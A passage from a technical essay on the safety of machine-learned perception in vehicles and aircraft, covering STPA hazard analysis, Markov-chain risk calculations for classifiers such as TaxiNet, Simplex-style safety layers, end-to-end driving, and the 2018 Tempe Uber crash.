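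The interface between the classifier and the policy can cause late braking even if each passes its own tests. Suppose the labels for a cyclist alternate between "pedestrian" and "vehicle". The policy never receives two "pedestrian" labels in a row or a full second of "vehicle" labels, so the car does not brake until the labels settle, although either label alone would have led to braking. The policy must therefore not restart its count when the label switches between these two. One second of labels has only 1,024 possible sequences of the two, so a program can try them all and check that the policy is braking by the end of each if the driver does nothing.

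The driver can contribute to a collision even when the classifier is right. Suppose a lorry has broken down in the road, and the classifier correctly labels it "vehicle". The policy warns the driver and waits one second. But the driver has felt the car brake by itself for pedestrians, takes the warning to mean that it is about to do so again, and waits too. At 90 km/h on a dry road, the car starts braking when it is 1.5 seconds from the lorry at that speed, and hits it at about 18 km/h. On the wet road, it hits the lorry at about 57 km/h.

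Leveson and Thomas treat people as controllers with process models, usually called mental models. Berger adds questions for examining these models, such as how a person came to hold a belief and what might have failed to correct it. Here, the driver's experience with pedestrians created the false belief, and the warning did not correct it. Two requirements follow. The policy must stop waiting once the impact is *v*/2*a* seconds away, which engineers can test with a simulated driver who never brakes. In driving simulator trials, an agreed share of real drivers must also brake within a second of the warning.

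A weaker requirement is easy to write. In Berger's example, a remote operator may not realise what happens if he stops sending mission plans during an operation, so the requirement is that the operator "must receive proper training". Nobody can test that until it specifies what the operator should be able to do after training. Berger does describe these requirements as a starting point that lacks technical detail.

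The driver can also turn one unsafe control action into another. If the car keeps braking for no reason, the driver may switch the system off, and then it will not brake for a pedestrian. This connection is easy to overlook in an error table, which lists false alarms and misses in separate rows.

Finally, a correct command may have no effect. The policy may command full braking early enough, but on a road that turns out to be icy. Leveson and Thomas have analysts look for these cases separately because no command was unsafe.

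### What STPA leaves open

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this applies only to the types, not to the situations an analyst lists under them. An analyst who never thinks of cows will not list a situation that involves one. Thomas concedes that his tables are "not infallible" because they depend on someone choosing the right variables, and Berger warns that anything missing from the control structure is likely to be missing from the results. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found more causes than older methods in every comparison, but even if that is right, any particular analysis may still have missed some.

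The analysis can also produce too many results to handle. Berger says there may be hundreds or thousands of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, with no built-in way to rank them. One remedy is to score each unsafe control action from 1 to 5 on severity, how little time there is to respond, and how poorly the analysts understand it, then multiply the scores. This brings back FMEA-style scoring, and in Berger's experience it mostly replaces analysing scenarios with choosing scores.

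STPA gives little help with analyzing the inside of a neural network. It can lead an analyst to ask why the classifier labels a man with a bicycle "other", but the answer lies in the training data and the network. In 2024, Leveson still listed extending STPA to machine learning as new research. The guide words that Qi and colleagues apply to data collection and training are more useful for answering such questions, so a team may well need both methods.

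Leveson leaves out probabilities on purpose. *Engineering a Safer World* describes an Air Force system with two relief valves, where the operator was to open the second if the first did not open. An indicator light showed that the first valve had power, but not whether it had opened. One day the first valve stayed shut with the light on, so the operator left the second closed, and there was an explosion. Analysts had correctly calculated that the valves were unlikely to fail together, but had not considered the wiring of the light. Leveson argues that if they had noticed the wiring error, they should have fixed it rather than assigned it a probability.

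She also says that two evaluations of probabilistic risk assessment found results that differed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that every accident she has seen had an assessment showing it could not happen. The second point is weaker than it sounds because it leaves out the systems that had such an assessment and no accident.

Her argument works well for hand-written rules. If alternating labels can defeat the invented policy, someone can rewrite it without knowing how often that will happen. But no team can remove all of a classifier's errors. The handbook's constraints are absolute, and no real network will meet a constraint such as "the classifier must label every pedestrian correctly."

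A team also cannot use STPA to choose between Rule A, which brakes on any "pedestrian" label, and Rule B, which waits for two in a row. STPA treats both missed braking and false braking as unsafe, and it assumes the worst surroundings for each, however rare. To choose, or to set the share of people with bicycles that the classifier must recognise in time, the team has to estimate how often each error will occur and what the car will then do.

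## View three: calculate the risk of the whole loop

In the third view, analysts treat the classifier and the response policy as one system and calculate how often it enters a hazardous state. Designers can use the result to choose numbers that a list of hazards can't determine, such as the score at which an object counts as a pedestrian or how fast a car may approach a crossing.

Speed is one such choice. In the taxiing system that Pai analysed, the camera has to start detecting a no-entry sign at 85 metres, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the aircraft slows at 6 m/s². At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), reacting and braking use up about 66 metres. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the 12 images that the confirmation rule needs. At 25 knots, 2.5 seconds remain, enough for about 25 images. It may therefore be cheaper to catch more signs by lowering the speed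 limit than by improving the network.

### From labels to a Markov chain

The calculation uses a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to every other. Rule B, under which the car brakes after two "pedestrian" labels in a row, makes a small one. Until the car brakes, the only thing that matters is whether the last label was "pedestrian". With a real pedestrian ahead, the invented classifier from the first section outputs that label nine times in ten:

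| Images so far | Not braking, last label wrong | Not braking, last label right | Braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.09 | 0.891 |
| 4 | 0.0109 | 0.0171 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.0028 | 0.0098 | 0.9874 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 0.0011 | 0.9985 |

Each row follows from the one above. For example, the car starts braking at the third image if it was not already braking and the second and third labels are both right, which adds 0.09 × 0.9 to the last column. After five images, the car has missed 1.26% of pedestrians, which matches the result of counting all 32 sequences.

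The chain also makes it easy to try other designs. If the radar passes on images 0.2 seconds earlier, Rule B gets seven images instead of five. It then misses 151 pedestrians per 100,000 instead of 1,261. False brakings rise only from 40 to 59 per 100,000 empty windows, compared with 4,901 under Rule A. If errors are independent, starting earlier looks much better than switching to Rule A.

Badithela and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general algorithm. They first fix what is really there, say a pedestrian on the pavement. For every state of the car and every label the classifier can output, the algorithm looks up the car's next state under the controller's rules. It then adds the probability of that label to the link between the two states. If *K*(*s*, *y*) is the state that follows state *s* after label *y*, and *C*(*y*, *x*) is the probability of label *y* when the truth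 is *x*, then

P(*s* → *s*′) = Σ *C*(*y*, *x*), summed over every label *y* for which *K*(*s*, *y*) = *s*′.

The algorithm adds the probabilities of labels that lead to the same response. If "pedestrian" and "object" both make the car slow down, for example, it adds their probabilities because confusing the two at that moment does no harm.

Engineers then write each safety requirement as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. A program called a model checker computes the probability that the chain satisfies the formula. Badithela and colleagues prove that the system they describe, in which classification errors are the only source of randomness, satisfies the formula with the same probability.

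### The car and the pavement

Their example is a road of 65 cells with a pavement beside cell 57. The car has three requirements:

- If a pedestrian is on the pavement, the car must stop in cell 56.
- If there is no pedestrian, it must not stop in cell 56.
- It must never stop in an earlier cell.

At each step, the car moves forward by as many cells as its speed, gets a new label and changes its speed by at most one. Its responses are the ones from the first section: it works towards a stop on "pedestrian", slows to a crawl (here, speed 1) on "object" and speeds up on "empty". The confusion matrix is an illustration, not a measurement:

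| Label | Pedestrian present | Object present | Pavement empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "pedestrian" | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| "object" | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| "empty" | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

If the car's maximum speed is 1, it can stop in one step, so only the last label before cell 56 matters. The car then stops for a pedestrian with probability 10/15, or 67%.

A car that starts in the first cell at speed 10 has to slow down at each of ten steps. It covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells and stops in cell 56 with no room to spare. During the first nine steps, either "object" or "pedestrian" slows the car. At the tenth, only "pedestrian" stops it, because the rule for objects keeps the car rolling. The probability of stopping is therefore (12/15)⁹ × (10/15), or about 0.0895. The paper gives 0.895, a serious misprint, since the car drives past the pedestrian about nine times in ten.

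A better classifier doesn't fully solve this. Suppose it recognises 99% of pedestrians and splits its misses evenly between the other two labels. The fast car then stops with probability 0.995⁹ × 0.99, or 94.6%, so it still fails to stop for about one pedestrian in 19.

A slower car can recover from mistakes. One wrong "empty" label raises its speed by one, and the next correct label can bring it down again. The car would need several "empty" labels close together to reach a speed too high to stop in time, and such a run of labels is unlikely. In the paper's results, a car that starts at speed 1 is equally likely to stop for the pedestrian whether its maximum speed is 3 or 10.

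Speed has the opposite effect when no pedestrian is there. A car with a maximum speed of 1 stops for an object if the last label is wrongly "pedestrian", so it passes the object correctly only 13 times in 15. A faster car stops only after several such errors, so it meets this requirement more often. A team that looked at only one requirement would misjudge the effect of speed.

The same is true of recall. Badithela and colleagues construct a matrix for any precision *p* and recall *r*, in which the chance of labelling an object or an empty pavement "pedestrian" is *r*(1/*p* − 1)/2. Take two possible settings of a classifier in a car with a maximum speed of 1, where the last label decides everything:

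| Setting | Stops for a pedestrian | Stops when no pedestrian is there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall 90%, precision 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Recall 99%, precision 70% | 99% | 21% |

If one crossing in a hundred has a pedestrian, then over 10,000 crossings the second setting makes the car stop for 9 more pedestrians and stop needlessly about 1,600 more times. Someone may well decide this is worth it. But the car now breaks the requirement not to stop needlessly much more often in order to better meet the requirement to stop for pedestrians, and you could not see this from recall alone.

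To combine the results into one overall probability, a team also needs to know how often there is a pedestrian on the pavement. The calculation includes only the requirements the team has thought of. None of the three covers traffic behind the car, so sudden braking adds nothing to the calculated risk. The team would have to find that hazard another way, for instance with STPA, before it could write a formula for it.

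### A real detector

*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's doctoral thesis, applies the method to PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data (distances measured with a laser). The data came from nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving recordings. Of about 23,500 pedestrians, the network labelled 63% correctly and 3% as obstacles, and missed the other 34%.

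Badithela made a separate matrix for each ten-metre band of distance, because errors at different distances affect different stages of the approach. The detection rate stayed between 60% and 66% in every band up to 40 metres. The matrices contain no pedestrians beyond 40 metres. A car travelling at 90 km/h on a wet road needs more than 60 metres to stop, so a calculation for such a car would lack data for the distance at which it has to start braking.

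Counting every pedestrian separately can be too strict, because a car only needs to detect one person to stop for a group. Badithela made another matrix whose labels are statements such as "there is a pedestrian". When at least one pedestrian was somewhere in a ten-metre-deep ring around the car, the network gave that label 75% of the time. This measure is too lenient, because the network may detect a pedestrian behind the car and miss the one in front. Badithela then divided each ring into patches about as wide as a car, and the calculated chance of stopping for a pedestrian fell between the results from the other two matrices.

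All these probabilities are low, and Badithela acknowledges that they are far from the failure rates of one in a million to one in a billion that people often expect of such systems. Two reasons are that the network used only lidar and that the car has no memory. If the car in the ten-step stop had this network's overall error rates, it would stop for a pedestrian about 1.5% of the time, because a single "empty" label would ruin the stop. A real car would normally keep track of a pedestrian it had already detected, so the low probabilities reflect the response policy as much as the network.

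Engineers can also run the calculation backwards, from a safety target to the recall it requires. Pai did this for a fixed rule that counts detections, and the thesis chapter does it for a moving car. Badithela sampled many possible error rates, calculated the chance of stopping for each, and fitted a straight line below the results:

chance of stopping ≥ 1.58 × recall − 0.622.

The classifier must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians for the car to stop for at least 89% of them. The line is simple enough to give to a machine-learning team, but it is too pessimistic when recall is high. At perfect recall, it gives only a 95.8% chance of stopping, although the controller would stop every time. A team with a target of 99% would have to go back to the full calculation.

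### Steering an aircraft with TaxiNet

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used a similar method on an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from each camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The safety requirements are that the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

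TaxiNet outputs continuous values, but Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted these into five positions (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and three headings, so that they could treat it as a classifier. They tested it on 11,108 images. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet labelled 4,748 correctly, a rate of 0.675. The full heading matrix is:

| Label | Truly straight | Truly left | Truly right |
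| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "straight" | 0.675 | 0.043 | 0.377 |
| "left" | 0.304 | 0.957 | 0.107 |
| "right" | 0.021 | 0 | 0.516 |

The controller combines the heading label with the position label:

| Position label | Heading "straight" | Heading "left" | Heading "right" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "centre" | Go straight | Turn right | Turn left |
| "left" or "far left" | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
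| "right" or "far right" | Turn left | Go straight | Turn left |

The controller treats "left" and "far left" alike, so confusing them has no effect on the steering. The same is true of "right" and "far right". About a tenth of TaxiNet's position errors are of this kind, but they still count against its accuracy.

The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and can leave the taxiway after three steering actions at the earliest. Calculating from the published matrices and model code gives, for three actions, a 0.91% chance that it leaves the taxiway and a 1.7% chance that it turns too far.

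Nearly all of the 0.91% comes from one chain of events:

1. The controller turns right when it should go straight, usually because TaxiNet has labelled the heading "left". This has a probability of 0.266.
2. The aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right, but the controller goes straight instead of turning back (0.199).
3. The aircraft is now far right, and the controller goes straight again (0.172).

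Multiplying the three gives 0.0091. The chance of leaving on the left is only about 1 in 18,000, mainly because TaxiNet recognises a left heading 96% of the time and a right heading only 52% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the position of the camera may explain the difference. The team could not see this difference from TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy of 70%, but the calculation shows that they need better results on aircraft that are pointing right.

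These percentages describe a very coarse model and are not estimates of the risk to a real Boeing aircraft. The model has only three headings, so a right turn by an aircraft that already points right always counts as exceeding 35 degrees, even if the aircraft was pointing only slightly right. The model also ignores the aircraft's speed and treats errors in position and heading as unrelated.

### What the guard changes

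Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime guard that examines values inside the network. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they looked for patterns in these values that accompanied errors of more than one metre or five degrees. One pattern combined eight conditions and matched 755 images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them. During operation, the guard discards any image that matches a pattern, and the system takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

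The guard passed 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. TaxiNet was more accurate on these, and the risks, worked out in the same way as before, are lower:

| | Without guard | With guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position accuracy | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading accuracy | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three actions | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turns too far within three actions | 1.7% | 0.76% |

Accuracy rises by only a few percentage points, but both risks fall by more than half, a drop that nobody could have calculated from the accuracy figures alone. To leave the taxiway, the aircraft has to go through all three steps of the chain above. The guard makes the first step 11% less likely, the second 25% and the third 35%, which together cut the risk of leaving the taxiway by 57%.

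SMIRK's guard rejects an object permanently, but TaxiNet's only makes the system take another image, so a rejection does less harm if the next image is better. If each image had an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, the system would reject ten in a row about three times in 100 million. It would abort far more often if something like glare on the lens spoiled all ten images.

### How certain the probabilities are

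PRISM, the model checker that Păsăreanu and colleagues used, took less than a tenth of a second to analyse a run of 30 steps. But it treats a figure such as 0.675 as exact, when it is an estimate from a limited number of images. The rates for an aircraft on the far right, which strongly affect the risk of leaving the taxiway, come from only 629 images.

They therefore also used a tool called FACT, which uses the number of images behind each rate to calculate a confidence interval for the final risk. FACT was much slower, and the longest run it could analyze within a two-hour limit was four steps, which allows only three steering actions. An aircraft would make far more corrections on a real taxiway.

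Even to get that far, they had to leave out every error they had never observed. For example, TaxiNet never labelled a left heading "right" in 2,101 images, so the simplified model sets the rate of that error to zero, although the true rate could be as high as about 0.14% (the 95% confidence limit). In a shorter run, where they could try both versions, leaving out such errors barely changed the result. That is reassuring for this system, but an unobserved error could matter more in a system where a single wrong label is enough to cause an accident.

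Based on Pai's work, a team may need about 26,400 independent images to be 99.9% sure that the sign detector's measured miss rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one. This tolerance is half the margin between the 10% requirement and the 12.4% limit. Pai describes the number of images as a worst-case figure and says that other statistical methods could reduce it.

The method also assumes that errors are independent and conditions are fixed. However, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate perception model for each environment condition, and *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses deliberately cautious models.

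Leveson's objection to probabilities applies here too, because a confidence interval accounts only for what is in the model. Pai's calculation assumes that the camera works, that images arrive uncorrupted and in the right order, and that nothing else on the airfield looks like a no-entry sign. If any of these assumptions is false, the real risk could be far higher than calculated, however many images the team collects.

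Comparing the calculated risks of two designs is safer than relying on either figure alone, because the model's omissions often affect both designs similarly. The TaxiNet model, however, has an omission that affects only the design with the guard. In the model, the aircraft stands still while the guard waits for a better image, but a real aircraft would keep rolling in the direction of its last command. The guard's true benefit is therefore probably smaller than calculated. To find out by how much, the team would have to add the aircraft's speed and the time between images to the model.

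## View four: change the architecture

Analysis can expose flaws in an interface, such as a classifier with no label for a cow or a rule that discards useful history, but someone has to change the design to fix them. Engineers who accept this disagree about what to change. Some keep the learned part and surround it with a simple safety layer that they can verify separately. Others remove the hand-written layer and train a network to turn sensor readings directly into driving commands.

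### The Simplex architecture

The safety layer comes from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. For example, a fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a short check confirms that the result is in order and no items are missing. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the list again, so the user gets a sorted list however bad the fast program is.

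*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an architecture for machines with three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do everything the complex one does. In a car, it might only brake. A Simplex monitor can take control away from the learned component altogether, whereas the TaxiNet guard discards an image and waits for another.

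The switching rule is the hard part of the design. The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident, but if it switches much earlier, the safe controller is in control most of the time. Designers therefore need to know which states the safe controller can recover from, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on a good rule.

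### Detecting obstacles without labels

Checking that a list is sorted is trivial, but checking that a road is clear is the task the network was supposed to do. The safety layer therefore needs perception too, which can also fail.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, reply that the safety layer needs much less perception than the driving software does. A car must locate an obstacle to avoid it but doesn't have to classify it, so their safety layer has no classifier. It uses an older geometric algorithm on data from a lidar, which sends out a vertical fan of laser beams. The algorithm calculates the slope between the points where neighbouring beams land. On a flat road the slope stays near zero, and a change of more than 10 degrees marks an obstacle.

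Because the algorithm is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could prove that, at distance *x*, it detects any obstacle at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large neural network.

The layer runs beside Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and compares the obstacles it detects with those Apollo detects. If Apollo has missed one that the car might hit before it can stop, the layer brakes. Below a calculated speed, this guarantees that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle of a given height that Apollo has missed.

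Bansal and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk and were not too close for the main lidar. The algorithm's detections matched 7,402 of them. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected those too. In 153 cases the labelled box was too large or out of place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. Zero misses is a good result, but the team was judging its own algorithm, and the same vehicle can appear in many consecutive frames.

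They then simulated a car driving towards a stationary vehicle that they had deleted from Apollo's output. Below the calculated limit of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), the car with the safety layer had the same results as one that braked from the first moment. Above the limit, it had more collisions.

The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, but not a pedestrian who steps into the road. It also assumes that the lidar works and that the air is clear enough. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. For the simulated lidar, a hundredth is one metre. Its lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 metres away, and the algorithm needs a point on the ground to start from, so the guarantee does not hold in dense fog.

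The layer also does not protect against wrong labels. It counts an obstacle as detected if Apollo reports something there, regardless of the label. In the invented braking system, a pedestrian labelled "other" would count as detected, and the response policy would keep the car moving. Bansal and colleagues accept a similar result for a deer that jumps in front of the car. The layer brakes while Apollo fails to detect the deer, but releases the brakes once Apollo detects it, even if the car then hits it. They reason that hitting the deer might be better than crashing into another vehicle, and the layer cannot determine which is worse. A safety layer would have to check the planned path as well as the list of objects to catch a bad response to a correct detection.

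### How late the switch can happen

A car travelling at speed *v* that starts braking after a delay *L* and slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*D* = *vL* + *v*²/2*a*.

The monitor can leave the learned part in charge until the obstacle is *D* metres away. The limit of 17.7 m/s implies that the layer can count on about 21 metres in which to stop, for an obstacle 0.75 metres high. Bansal and colleagues assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, although the worst times they measured for the layer's two steps add up to 0.048 seconds. With a delay of 0.05 seconds, the monitor has this much time to spare once the obstacle is 21 metres away:

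| Speed | Distance needed, dry road (7.5 m/s²) | Time to spare | Distance needed, wet road (5 m/s²) | Time to spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 7.2 m | 1.38 s | 10.5 m | 1.05 s |
| 14 m/s (50 km/h) | 13.8 m | 0.52 s | 20.3 m | 0.05 s |
| 17 m/s (61 km/h) | 20.1 m | 0.05 s | 29.8 m | None |

In the last case, the car hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h even if the layer brakes at once. The speed limit therefore has to be lower on wet roads, and the layer needs a way to detect a wet road.

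At 14 m/s on the dry road, switching 0.1 seconds too late leads to an impact at about 16 km/h, and switching 0.3 seconds too late leads to one at 29 km/h. The time between lidar scans also adds delay. At two scans a second, an obstacle can go unscanned for half a second, which uses up nearly all of the 0.52 seconds to spare.

### When the fallback does harm

Fallbacks carry risks. Braking can cause rear-end collisions, and a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. A layer that ignores what objects are will also brake for many that don't matter.

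In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured this problem by simulating a car passing an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, ten times with each design. The learned driver alone always finished the route. With the original safety layer, the car finished once, and the layer braked it to a stop in the other nine runs. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane and the learned driver failed to detect it, the learned driver alone hit it every time, and adding the layer always prevented the collision.

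They solve this by letting the safety layer use the learned driver's lane detection. The layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. The car then finished seven of the ten routes, still without a collision. It took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone.

Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that it may do so if neither the output nor the function that the layer guards depends on the other. For example, a layer that guards obstacle detection may use lane detection, because obstacle detection doesn't use it. The layer may not rely on an earlier processing step that feeds obstacle detection, because one fault in that step could make both the network and the layer fail.

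Lane and obstacle detection use the same cameras and lidar, so glare could spoil both at once even though neither uses the other's output. When both fail, a safety layer that uses lane detection can add a large risk under Bansal and colleagues' own formulas, although they call the added risk marginal. Suppose a lane fault alone causes an accident 10% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 80% of the time without a safety layer, and a lane fault misleads the lane-based layer half the time. If both faults occur, the risk of an accident is 82% with no safety layer, 10% with the original layer and 46% with the lane-based one.

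The layer can also warn the planner about an obstacle and let it choose a new path before braking. Bansal and colleagues tried this in a different simulator, and the car finished 29 of 39 routes. This approach worked when the planner changed lanes before the car reached the braking zone.

### Training from camera to steering

Supporters of end-to-end driving think the labels and rules are the problem. In a traditional design, engineers train the perception system to score well on detection, which may have little to do with good driving. The planner then works from simplified outputs that leave out much of what the sensors recorded. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes these "brittle interfaces" as the reason end-to-end driving emerged.

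A "pedestrian" label, for example, does not record which way the person is looking. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, as saying that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. In an end-to-end system, the network learns what information to pass on. A training program compares the network's driving with an example, often a human driver's, and uses the difference to adjust every part of the network, including the parts that process images. Such training would not penalize confusing "left" with "far left", which had no effect on TaxiNet's steering, and nobody would have to rate confusions by hand, as Gao and colleagues did.

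The other complaint is that the rules are hard to write. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference in 2025 that Tesla had found "codifying human values" very difficult. An example is the choice between a pedestrian ahead and a lorry close behind. Elluswamy would rather have the system learn such choices from data. He also calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined", as quoted in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*.

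Other companies make the same case. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* reports that Alex Kendall founded the British company Wayve on the belief that one large network would beat hand-coded modules. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced a driving model called Alpamayo in January 2026 and said the company trains it "literally from camera-in to actuation-out". All three companies are promoting their own products, and none of them compares accident rates in these statements.

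Without the labels, the system still runs in a closed loop. If the car drifts slightly from the path a human would have taken, it reaches situations that are rare in its training data, and its errors can grow until it leaves the road or hits something. A network can therefore match recorded human driving closely and still drive badly. Imitation also weights an error by how far it moves the car from the human's path, rather than by how much harm it does.

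### What remains to inspect

Elluswamy concedes that Tesla's old modular system was much easier to debug. In the invented braking system, an engineer can find the rule that releases the brakes after one "other" label and rewrite it. An end-to-end network has no such rule, so the engineer has to add training examples, retrain the network and check that nothing else has become worse. Guan and colleagues think the strongest form of the "black box" criticism is that failures are hard to locate. Some driving models now output explanations of their decisions in words, but these may not match what produced the path.

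The methods from the earlier sections are limited to different degrees when a network goes straight from images to steering. Analysts can still list unsafe control actions, because these don't refer to labels. But no program can try every sequence of camera images, as one could with the invented policy's labels. Badithela's calculation needs a confusion matrix and a table of responses, and the network provides neither.

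*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, 2025) instead divides the safety argument for an end-to-end car by stage of development, from setting requirements through testing to monitoring after release. Each piece of evidence then belongs to a stage, but the argument does not show where in the network a requirement is met. Guan and colleagues find that the public evidence for end-to-end systems is still mostly benchmark results, not formal guarantees.

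Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety standard at scale. Waymo has not published the results behind this claim. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt also favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

### Learned planners with rule-based checks

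The two camps are closer in practice than their statements suggest. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and a system with several modules can be trained that way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a system. Its modules pass learned representations to one another, so the planner is not limited to labels, but they also output objects and road features that other software can check.

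A separate layer then checks every path the planner proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as a "hard backstop" that applies physical limits and traffic laws. Because it checks the path, it could catch a bad response to a correctly detected pedestrian, which Perception Simplex would not. But the layer uses AI, so it is not the simple, provable component that Sha had in mind. According to the 2025 post, the objects produced by the driving model also help to validate its paths. If the check relies on those objects, it could miss a pedestrian who is missing from them. Bansal and colleagues' rule is meant to exclude this kind of shared fault.

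Nvidia's design is closer to Simplex. It runs Alpamayo beside a traditional stack, which Nvidia says has its own safety-certified perception and planning. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this design. Kani reports in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the CLA had the best overall safety score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. But that score also covers how well the car protects people in a crash, and it does not test the switching rule.

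The switching rule may be the weak point. Huang said that an evaluator returns control to the simpler stack when the system is "not very confident", according to TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026). A Simplex monitor switches when the safe controller is about to lose the ability to recover, however confident the network is. If switching depends only on confidence, a network that is confidently wrong stays in control. Guan and colleagues warn that confidence estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, which is when the car most needs the fallback.

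In these designs, hand-written rules reject actions instead of choosing them, much as a tool policy blocks an LLM agent's call. A strict check can leave the car stuck in traffic, and a lax one lets dangerous paths through. A check that intervenes often can also hide how badly the planner drives. Guan and colleagues therefore want developers to publish what triggers the check, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress, comfort and traffic violations. Collision counts alone would not have revealed the original Perception Simplex's needless stops.

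## Did the classifier or the response fail? Three incidents

Records of three incidents are detailed enough to trace a wrong label to the harm. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian it had just run over. In Baltimore County, Maryland, a gun detector sent a false alert from a high school, and armed police came even though reviewers had cancelled the alert. In that case, people following a written procedure carried out most of the response.

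| | Tempe, 2018 | San Francisco, 2023 | Baltimore County, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True state | A woman is pushing a bicycle across the road, away from a crossing | The car has hit a woman with its front and run over her | Nobody has a gun |
| Label | "Vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" by turns | "Side impact" | "Gun" |
| Rule | Forget an object's earlier positions when its label changes; hold back emergency braking for one second | Pull over after a side impact | The safety office cancels false alerts; other staff get alerts for information only |
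| Action | The car does not brake hard | The car stops, then drives on | The principal reports the alert and police respond |
| Loss | The woman dies | The car drags her about 20 feet | Police draw guns on a student and handcuff him |

To tell whether the classifier or the response failed, you can check whether correcting only the label or changing only the rules would have prevented the harm. In San Francisco, either change would have prevented the dragging, and in Baltimore County either would have kept the police away. In Tempe, better rules would probably have been enough, but it is unclear whether the right label would have been.

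### Tempe, March 2018

The main record is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Elaine Herzberg was crossing a road at night as the car approached at about 72 km/h (45 mph). Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian:

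| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | "Vehicle" | None |
| 5.2 | "Other" | Not moving |
| 4.2 | "Vehicle" | Not moving |
| 3.9 | "Vehicle" | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle" | Not moving |
| 2.5 | "Bicycle" | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other" | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
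| 1.2 | "Bicycle" | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal for its label. It usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and ignored the object unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so after most changes Herzberg seemed to be standing still, although she was walking towards the car's lane.

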